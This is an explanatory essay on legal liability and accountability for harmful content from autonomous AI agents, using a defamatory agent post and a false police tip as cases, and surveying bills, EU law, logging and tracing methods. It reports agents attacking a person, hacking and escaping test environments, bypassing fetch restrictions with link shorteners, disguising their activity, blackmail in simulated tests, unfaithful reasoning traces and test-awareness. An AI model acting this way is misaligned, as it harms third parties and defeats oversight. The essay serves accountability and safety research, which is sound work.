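One critic in the comments found the criminal part of the proposal absurd, arguing that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills if it bites someone, but that no court should treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Supporters replied that an agent is more like an employee than a dog, because a short instruction can lead it to do an enormous range of things and it can take the law into account. But another reader noted that American prosecutors seldom charge a company over one junior employee's misconduct, so treating the agent as an employee might lead to very few prosecutions.

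The dog-bite critic has the stronger argument about punishment. Intent on the agent's part may be a reasonable ground for making somebody pay damages, but it doesn't show that the person or company paying deserves condemnation.

### Making the agent a legal person

The law already treats companies as persons, and in some countries rivers and deities too, so a legal person does not have to be conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. Utah and Idaho have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

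If AI agents were legal persons, a victim would have one obvious defendant. Shambaugh could sue MJ Rathbun itself. He would not have to find out who ran it, which may be the greatest obstacle to his claim, or work out how much of the attack came from the operator's file and how much from the developers' training.

He would probably win a judgment against an agent with no money. Operators could even use the agent to shield their own assets, as people do with companies. The standard reply is to require every agent to carry insurance or hold funds before it can operate. That would solve the money problem, but a legislature could just as easily require the operator to buy the insurance without making the agent a legal person.

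It is also hard to say what the person would be. MJ Rathbun consisted of some accounts, a folder of text files and models from several companies that other customers were using at the same time. If the operator copied the folder to a new machine, two agents would share the same past, and there would be no obvious way to decide which owed Shambaugh damages.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

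No legislature has adopted any of these five remedies in full for content that agents produce. California made a smaller change with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law covers hobbyists as well as companies and isn't limited to particular kinds of harm, but it doesn't create strict liability. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including fault. Defendants can dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else for part of it.

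If California's AB 316 applied to MJ Rathbun, the operator could not use the defense that the agent acted alone. They could still argue that they could not have foreseen a researched attack on a volunteer, which is nearly the same argument but is allowed under the law. AB 316 is most useful against a defendant whose whole defense is that the machine acted independently. It doesn't help a public figure prove actual malice, and it has no effect on prosecutions.

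### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took that position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to escape responsibility. If somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he argued, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

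Ferguson is right that calling an agent "rogue" can distract from the company that ran it. In his example, though, somebody told the tool what to do. When nobody requested the content, his comparison identifies who should answer for the agent but doesn't explain what they did wrong.

The lack of intent may not matter much to the FTC, because its ban on unfair practices depends on injury to consumers and doesn't require intent. According to reports at the end of September, it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped isolated test environments.

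Ferguson had earlier opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled its order against the company. His two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have misused its tool, whereas in the recent hacking incidents the AI companies were running the agents themselves.

The FTC is unlikely to help Shambaugh because it polices commerce, and a hobbyist offering free code to a volunteer project is a poor target even if the post caused damage. Anthropic is a more plausible target. After it disclosed the Philadelphia tip, a new White House task force warned that companies must report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", Eastland reports. The warning did not specify any penalties.

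### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap in the hacking statute with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. It has not become law.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detail about the bill's terms. It reports that developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the test for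 users more simply, as "reckless deployment". The difference could decide cases, because an operator can be reckless about a break-in without knowing that one will happen.

Neither version would cover MJ Rathbun or the false tip, since those agents didn't hack anything. The bill is still a useful model because it replaces the missing intent with what the developer knew about the agent's abilities and what the developer did about them, both of which a prosecutor might be able to prove. A similar law on harmful content could make liability depend on whether a developer knew that its agents invent accusations and whether it took reasonable steps to stop them.

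Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc, so it is closer to strict liability than the Hawley–Murphy bill. Shambaugh is the sort of third party the CLAIM Act is meant to help, because he never used the agent or agreed to anyone's terms. Whether it would help him depends on whether the final text counts a damaged reputation as harm, and on how it deals with *Gertz*.

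An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and able to pay. That would be generous to an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who had far more control over the agent than any developer did. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the Act would apply to any lawsuit started after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it could in principle cover a post from February 2026.

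If the three proposals haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress, though not for this kind of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules address the complaint that victims can't see what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

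The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work, but not for harm to their reputation. According to its preamble, privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves for a claim. A maintainer might therefore have a claim for a diagnosed illness that developed after an agent's attack, but not for losing the respect of colleagues.

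The directive would be hard to apply to MJ Rathbun's post for other reasons too. It mainly covers manufacturers, not hobbyists who use their products, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include the program the agent ran on. In 2025 the European Commission also abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. Victims of defamation in Europe therefore still depend on national law, such as the German rules that let publishers stop Google's false summaries without showing that anyone was at fault.

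### Why punishment without fault meets more resistance

When an agent damages someone's reputation, the victim bears the loss unless the operator compensates them. It can therefore be fair to make a blameless operator pay compensation, since they chose to run the agent and stood to benefit from it. Punishment, by contrast, doesn't repair anything for the victim. It adds a new harm, and a conviction publicly marks the defendant as a wrongdoer, which is hard to justify if they took every sensible precaution.

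American courts allow convictions without proof of intent for some crimes, mostly those with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. The defendant in *Staples v. United States* (1994) faced up to ten years in prison for having an unregistered machine gun. The Court required prosecutors to prove he knew about the features that made the weapon a machine gun, partly because the penalty was so severe.

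The Hawley–Murphy bill comes close to that line. Its phrase "should have known" describes negligence, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Negligence can already be criminal, as when a gross lack of care causes a death. But imprisoning someone for ordinary carelessness about what an agent might do would be a large step, especially while there is no consensus on which safeguards are reasonable.

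A company convicted of a crime can't go to prison, so its punishment is usually a fine. Damages and civil penalties also cost money, and a claimant or regulator can usually obtain them on a lower standard of proof. A company can also insure against many civil claims, which makes victims more likely to receive something. Supporters of criminal liability argue that companies take it more seriously than lawsuits, and they may be right about the publicity.

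Under the no-fault proposal, prison would mainly threaten individuals. A student who ran a downloaded model at home could face a criminal sentence for an attack they never saw, while a large developer whose model did the same thing would pay a fine. The person who made the proposal accepted that the law should be more lenient with individuals. A reader then asked what criminal liability would add if individuals were spared prison, since companies can't be imprisoned.

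## Keeping logs that can show who intended what

Much of the uncertainty about MJ Rathbun comes from missing records. Outsiders have never seen the operator's private messages to the agent or a dated history of its personality file, so Shambaugh had to estimate the operator's role from apostrophes, timing and tone. An action log, which is a time-stamped record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, outputs and permissions, could have replaced most of that guesswork.

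*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee. But most agent software keeps logs to help programmers find bugs. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a consumer-finance business where no agent framework's own logs could support the explanation that a lender owes a rejected applicant. Establishing what somebody intended is at least as hard as supporting that explanation.

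### What the log should contain

Each entry in the table is relevant to a different question about a person's state of mind. The last column lists who besides the operator might have a copy.

| Entry | Question it bears on | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Every instruction, with its author and time | Did anyone ask for the content, openly or by implication? | The company whose model received it |
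| Every version of the personality file, and who changed it | Did the operator write the combative lines, or know about them? | The model company, if the software sends the file with each call |
| Permissions, and who granted or removed them | Had somebody thought about this risk and accepted it? | The platform that issued the account |
| Tool calls, including failed and blocked ones | Was the harm a means to the agent's goal? | The website or service the agent used |
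| Outputs, including unpublished drafts | What would a person who read them have known? | The platform, for published text |
| Reasoning traces | What did the agent appear to be aiming at, and did it register the risk? | The model company |
| Approvals, with the exact text approved | Did a person know what was about to go out? | A separate approval system |
| What a person opened, and when | Did they know, suspect or avoid finding out? | The chat or email service |

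Software can easily lose track of who wrote an instruction, because a model may receive the operator's messages, scheduled reminders and text from web pages in one long input. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that without a record of how an agent reached its decisions, investigators will struggle to tell planted instructions from the agent's own errors. In AISI's tests, some agents acted on messages that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. If a log labelled all these messages and other text "input", investigators couldn't tell from it where the idea came from.

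Records of blocked attempts can show what a person was responding to. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval the second time. If the log contains only the final email, the approval looks routine, but a record of the blocked attempt may show that the approver had been warned. Nian and colleagues also prove that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many other events the log contains.

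An approval is poor evidence unless the log shows what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of a permission covering that recipient and attachment. Zhao concludes that the email broke the firm's policy, and that the click proves only that the chat window recorded a confirmation under someone's account, not what the person understood or intended.

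Recording what a person read is even harder. Software can record that a draft was open on the operator's screen for four minutes, which is good evidence of knowledge but not proof, since the operator might not have been reading it. It can also record that the operator turned off notifications just after two complaints arrived, which would be useful evidence of wilful blindness.

### How far one log could shift the odds

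Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. If a complete log then turned up with no message from the operator between the rejection of the code and the post, updating the estimates would mean multiplying each by the chance of finding such a log if that explanation were true, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. The chances of finding the log are invented here.

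| Explanation | Before | Chance of such a log | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted alone | 75% | 0.9 | 0.675 | 97.0% |
| Operator ordered or approved it | 20% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 2.9% |
| Human posed as the agent | 5% | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The first chance is below 1 because an operator uninvolved in the attack might have sent an unrelated message during those hours. The second is above zero because the operator could have given the order another way, such as by editing a memory file, or could have read the draft and let it through without saying anything. The third is very small because a human impostor would have had to produce a convincing log of an agent at work.

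This result holds only if the operator could not have changed the log. If the operator supplied the file and could have deleted an incriminating message first, a clean log is nearly as likely from a guilty operator as from an innocent one. With 0.8 in place of both 0.1 and 0.02, the same calculation gives about 77%, 18% and 5%, so the log provides almost no evidence.

An authentic message ordering the attack would be much stronger evidence, because it would rule out the first explanation. Zhao proves a similar asymmetry for claims about agents in general. One verified exception disproves "a person approved every email", but confirming that claim requires evidence that the records include every email. An operator who wants to show that they never asked for something therefore needs a more complete log than an accuser who has found the request.

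### Why somebody else should keep a copy

In most agent systems, the only record of what the agent did comes from the software that runs it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software. They also found unintentional gaps. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records indicated the omission.

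Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. One model identified 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37%.

They then kept a second log outside the agent software, at the points where it called the model and acted on its surroundings. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of records, with no false alarms in 84 clean ones. The model company's stored copies of the calls matched the outside log exactly, which suggests that model companies could provide the second log in a real dispute.

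The companies whose models MJ Rathbun used may have had dated copies of its personality file, because OpenClaw sends the file to the model at every call. If the agent rewrote the file, their records should also contain the model's request to do so. If a line about not standing down appeared between two calls without such a request, a person or another program probably added it. This method would work only if the companies kept the calls, and each company's records would have gaps if the agent switched between companies.

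**Sealing a log** is a weaker protection. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes storing these codes on a blockchain, where the operator can't rewrite them. But a seal cannot show that an entry was true or that nothing was left out. Dai and colleagues made an agent program omit or invent text as it ran, and its hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

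Sealing would still help with an operator who had no reason to lie until the attack attracted attention. If an outside party received the codes every few minutes, an operator who panicked a day later could not delete a message without leaving a trace. The added delay is a poor reason not to do this. Nian and colleagues measured a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that checked each action and sealed the record.

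### What a reasoning trace can prove

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Rejected plans are particularly useful for judging an agent's aim. If MJ Rathbun's trace showed that the agent had considered a polite appeal and chosen an attack because the maintainer might give in, that would be evidence that the harm was a means to its goal.

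However, the trace may leave out what influenced the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Those models are old, and the task was much simpler than running a blog, but the result shows that a plausible trace can omit a decisive influence. OpenAI researchers also found that year that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. A clean trace is therefore weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce clean traces. Some companies also give customers only a summary of the trace, so an operator's log may not contain the original.

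A trace is more convincing when other records support it. If the agent wrote "find something embarrassing about the maintainer, then publish it", searched for the maintainer's name a minute later and published a post that evening, its actions match its written plan. An innocent explanation that appears only after someone complains deserves much less weight. Investigators can also rerun the agent with the suspected motive removed, as in the counterfactual tests on language models.

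Even an accurate trace is evidence about the agent. If it contains "my operator wants this person humiliated", the model may have inferred that from the personality file or made it up. An investigator should look for the operator's message before treating the trace as evidence of the operator's purpose.

### Identifying an agent

A log is of little use to a victim who can't find out who was running the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that could help: identifiers attached to what an agent does, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier, such as a watermark on an image or a line of code in a request to a website, could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, the developer and the user. With such a card, GitHub could have found out within minutes of the post who was running MJ Rathbun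 and what goal the operator had declared.

The declared goal would show only what the operator wrote on the card, and someone planning harassment would be unlikely to declare it. An identifier is better evidence of who was responsible for the agent than of what they wanted.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that identifiers should distinguish individual running agents, not just types of agent or model, and link each agent to the people behind it. In the AISI tests, later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts, so an account name alone would not have shown which agent did what. The paper also suggests assigning responsibility to named roles in advance instead of searching for a single decisive person after something goes wrong. That would help a court find a defendant, but holding a named role doesn't show that the person had a guilty mind.

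Identifiers are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent and serves it to customers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people can avoid identifiers by downloading a model or combining systems from several providers, much as MJ Rathbun's operator did. They suggest that cloud computing companies could watch for very large deployments, but a hobbyist running one agent would not stand out.

### Tracing an agent to an account

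Before the operator came forward, The Shamblog asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to get in touch and prove they ran it by sending a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to expose impostors, but it identifies the operator only if they cooperate.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need the operator's help. They start from the fact that each side has only part of the evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim could see the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic which company was behind it, while OpenAI had the records of its own models.

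The method connects the two halves with a marker. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts something distinctive where the agent will read it and notes the time. It then asks model companies to search their records from a short period around that time for the marker. A company that finds it can identify the customer's account without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

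The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as an invented case number in a support message. When the operator wasn't filtering the agent's input, the researchers recovered every string they had planted in conversations and in the servers of a hacking exercise. But an operator who wants to hide can use software to reword the input before it reaches the model. For those cases, the researchers used combinations of features that survive rewording, such as a writer's mood, habits and choice of topic.

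With five such features planted, the search found 96% to 97% of marked items in all three settings. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. An opponent who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote each one reduced detection in conversations to 19%. Planting nine features raised detection to 85% against the same kind of attack. That attack also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would have left the agent with less information.

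Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many innocent customers. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% error rate would implicate 150 innocent customers. A stricter setting cut the error rate to 0.2%, or 20 customers, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues rightly treat the output as a ranked list of leads to investigate.

The method might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which kept reading GitHub comments for days after the attack. Someone could have replied to one of its code submissions with an invented reference number. Shambaugh's rejection might itself have served as a marker, since Chocron and colleagues count any long enough passage that is unique in the search period. But it was on a public page, so other agents could have read it too. Several companies would also have had to search, because the operator switched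 models. A match would have led to an account holder, but a court would still have needed the account's messages to learn what that person had asked for. The method can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on its operator's own computer.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in hiring, credit and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and oversee its operation. The listed purposes do not include finding out who asked for a particular output.

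For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify what to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who checked the results. That is the closest the article comes to requiring a record of what a human looked at, and it doesn't cover an agent that writes blog posts.

These duties haven't started. In July 2026 the European Union set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

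The EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have a similar duty. Six months would have been long enough for the Philadelphia tip, but not for many lawsuits. A claimant in England normally has a year to sue for defamation, so a company could lawfully delete the log before the claimant sues.

MJ Rathbun would almost certainly fall outside these rules. The Act does not list fixing bugs in scientific software as a high-risk use, and its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

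### Standards and the Federal Trade Commission

Standards bodies are working out the details the Act leaves open. The international standard on AI logging is ISO/IEC 24970, and its European counterpart is part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that both support Article 12. Zhao reports that neither was final in late September.

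Other drafts have gaps that matter for determining intent. A September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident records. But according to Zhao, its minimum fields cover the action an agent requested without details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum by showing that an agent sent an email but not to whom. Draft documentation templates from the US standards agency NIST cover models and datasets and leave whole systems for later, so they have no field for an approval step. Zhao proposes tying each approval to the exact details approved and naming a second record-keeper for every important type of action.

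In the United States, the pressure to keep logs comes more from possible investigations than from rules. Ferguson, the FTC chair, rejects detailed European-style requirements but has argued that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, who reports the remark, infers that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is good advice, but it is one commentator's reading, not an FTC requirement. Ferguson's remark is only partly right, because an audit trail can show that nobody asked an agent to invent a witness but not whether the people running it should have expected that.

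### Private data and divided records

A log detailed enough to show what an operator wanted also reveals a lot about other people. An agent with access to somebody's email may copy messages from friends, patients or clients into its log without their consent. Chan and colleagues warn that governments and companies could use such records for surveillance, and suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. For example, a regulator might normally receive only totals and have to show a compelling need before reading an identifiable person's log.

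Chan and colleagues describe model companies that promised business customers not to keep their inputs and outputs, though some deleted them only after a short delay. Google kept them for 72 hours. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward six days after the attack, so under terms like these the model companies would already have deleted their copies.

Even where records survive, no single party may have enough of them to show who intended what. GitHub can show what MJ Rathbun published, and a model company can show what its own model received, but the record of who edited a file between calls may exist only on the operator's machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping their records consistent. For a hobbyist's agent, that person is the operator, who also has the strongest reason to leave something out.

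As a compromise, the operator could keep the full text while an outside party keeps only a sealed code and a time for each message. The outside party would learn nothing private but could later confirm that the operator's copy was unchanged. It couldn't detect a message the operator never logged, so the most consequential actions, such as publishing a post about a named person, need an independent record.

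### Logs that nobody reads

Anthropic found the false Philadelphia tip 72 days after its agent submitted it. It was also slow to find its earlier break-ins at three organisations. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the first happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts. AISI, by contrast, noticed its agents' activity after three days because its security team was already monitoring the network.

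An unread log neither prevents harm nor gives anyone knowledge of it. The Supreme Court's reasoning about the newspaper's unread files in *New York Times v. Sullivan* could also apply to a transcript on a company's server. The log may still help to prove negligence if a reasonable company would have read it. Monitoring that blocks an action before it happens is a separate safeguard, and it can work without storing a log.

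### Do logging duties discourage record-keeping?

Without a duty to keep logs, a careful operator who keeps them can end up worse off than a careless one who doesn't. The logs might show that the careful operator saw a warning and ignored it, while the other operator can plead ignorance. Developers face the same problem with safety tests. Brinsa warns that incident logs are starting to look like evidence, which could lead a cautious lawyer to advise keeping fewer of them.

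A duty to keep logs weakens that incentive, because having no log becomes a violation. It can also make a missing log stronger evidence that the operator was involved. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 60% of operators whose agents acted alone have no usable log, compared with 90% of those who ordered an attack or wrote one themselves. A missing log would then lower Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted alone only to about 67%. If logging became so routine that only 5% of operators whose agents acted alone lacked a log, and the 90% figure stayed the same, a missing log would lower the estimate to about 14%.

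Courts should be careful about inferring wrongdoing from a missing log. Zhao's example includes a server log lost while a company was moving its files, which Zhao would report as a record-keeping failure without assuming that anyone broke the policy. In American federal courts, when someone loses electronic records they should have preserved, a judge can generally tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable only after finding that the person intended to deprive the other side of them. The parties may therefore also dispute whether a missing log was lost with that intent.

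A duty to keep logs may still discourage useful records. Companies might log only what the rules list, delete everything after six months and discuss awkward decisions by phone. Article 12 makes this easier because it is vague, and a company can comply without recording who wrote an instruction or changed a personality file. A rule that required both records would be harder to evade and would also protect operators who never asked for the harm.

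## Preventing agents from producing such content

A log can help a court after an agent has published an attack on someone online, but preventing the attack would be better for the victim. Prevention is difficult because an operator who gives an agent a broad goal leaves it to choose the means, and nobody can list every harmful means in advance.

### Why lists of prohibitions run out

The agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police arguably broke none of Anthropic's listed prohibitions, because none of them covered filling in a form. Anthropic could add forms to the list, but another agent might then email the detectives instead.

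Agents also find ways around limits that people did think to set. Anthropic describes Claude models that used link shorteners to get past restrictions in their tool for fetching web pages.

Lawyers deal with a similar problem when they choose between rules and standards. Rane contrasts a rule against driving faster than 25 miles per hour with a standard against driving at excessive speed in bad weather. The rule is easier to apply, but the standard covers situations its author never imagined. Courts also infer what people leave unsaid. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer argued that the man with exclusive rights to market her designs had never promised to try to sell them. Judge Cardozo held that he had implicitly made that promise.

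Someone who hires a programmer to fix bugs likewise implies that the programmer should not slander people who reject the fixes. Rane points out that we can infer such terms between humans because we understand their motives, but can't yet make the same assumptions about a language model.

MJ Rathbun's personality file made the problem worse by following two prohibitions with "Everything else is fair game." An agent that took this literally had permission to do anything the author had forgotten to ban.

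An operator can list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. MJ Rathbun's operator could have allowed it only to submit code, answer technical questions about that code and publish a weekly list of its submissions. Those rules would have excluded a personal attack even if nobody had foreseen one. But the agent also can't do useful things its operator forgot to allow.

After discovering the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these," according to Bot Mutiny. Cutting off access would have stopped the tip, but an agent that contributes to public software needs the internet to do its job.

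### Written standards of conduct

Before an operator writes a personality file, the developer has usually decided how the model should behave in situations its instructions don't cover. Anthropic trains its general-access models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants from them. The document sets a higher standard for uninstructed behaviour than for behaviour an operator or user requested. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that other people freely cause with its help. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and the agent caused the harm directly.

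Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the constitution, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because situations often arise that the rules' writers didn't foresee. They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule where it makes no sense. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help even when that isn't in the person's interest might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

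The constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for extreme cases such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Only one of them, the ban on generating child sexual abuse material, names a type of content discussed here in connection with agents. Claude has to use judgement about libel, false witness statements and impersonation.

Even Claude's hard constraints depend on something like a state of mind. They are meant mainly for cases where Claude acts "knowingly and intentionally", or thinks it quite likely that an action falls into a banned category. A model that misreads its situation can therefore cause the harm without breaking the constraint, just as a person who is unaware of the facts can be not guilty of an offence that requires knowledge.

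Elsewhere, Claude is supposed to weigh the likelihood, severity and reversibility of a harm, among other factors. A useful test for manipulation in the constitution is whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects that person to be upset on finding out. The agent in AISI's tests that invented identities and then disguised its earlier activity would fail both parts. MJ Rathbun made its accusations openly, so it would fail only the second.

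OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses broad goals more directly. It instructs models to stay within a scope of autonomy that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The scope covers which sub-goals a model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop to ask. It also tells models to assume that users want side effects kept under control, and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

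That would be a good reason for a bug-fixing agent not to investigate a volunteer's character. But the scope depends on the operator, and MJ Rathbun's operator arguably widened it with "respond how you want". The guidance on side effects also centres on what the user would endorse. Shambaugh was not the user, so other parts of the document would have to protect him.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement addresses the "persistence" that Anthropic blamed for most of the incidents in its October report. Its effect on an agent like MJ Rathbun would depend on whether the model treated a maintainer's refusal as a rule or as an obstacle. Microsoft had not yet used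 the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

Relying on judgement makes a model harder to predict, and a cautious model may refuse harmless work. Askell and Carlsmith warn that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe. A written standard also describes only the behaviour the developer hopes for, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always match it.

### Teaching models the reasons

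Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models used blackmail in Anthropic's simulated office. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When the model had an email account and faced a crisis, it fell back on patterns from the text it had originally learned from, probably including science fiction about treacherous AI.

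The researchers then compared several ways to fill the gap, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a similar temptation reduced the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. To produce the examples with reasoning, the researchers instructed a model to think carefully about rules, honesty and human authority, then removed that instruction before training.

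Example conversations in which a person described an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked just as well, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This is encouraging because developers can't write a training example for every harmful message an agent might send.

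One possible drawback of ethical training is that a model with firm ethical views will act on them without being asked. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best record in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but it leaked confidential material more often than any other model when Lynch and colleagues confronted it with apparent wrongdoing. There were too few leaks to show that ethical training caused them, but they suggest that a model has to learn both what is right and when to leave a decision to people. The most effective instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used to produce training examples included this kind of deference.

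### A perfect score and a false tip

Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had a perfect record on the blackmail test. In Anthropic's summary of the training research, Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely. The model's test score was never strong evidence that it would behave well elsewhere, so the false tip does not necessarily mean that its good behaviour failed to generalise.

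Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. In the researchers' experiments, such training lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on a broader set of checks. Haiku 4.5 also often recognised that it was being tested, and showed clear awareness of this in all three scenarios, according to a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model that Willison (2025) reproduces. Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real crisis.

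The false tip was also a different kind of failure from the one in the blackmail test, where the model has to resist an obvious temptation. On the Philadelphia website, nobody was obstructing the agent, and it had little to gain from lying. It was producing example content for a form, apparently without considering that detectives might read it. Learning to resist temptation doesn't help a model that fails to notice it is about to do harm.

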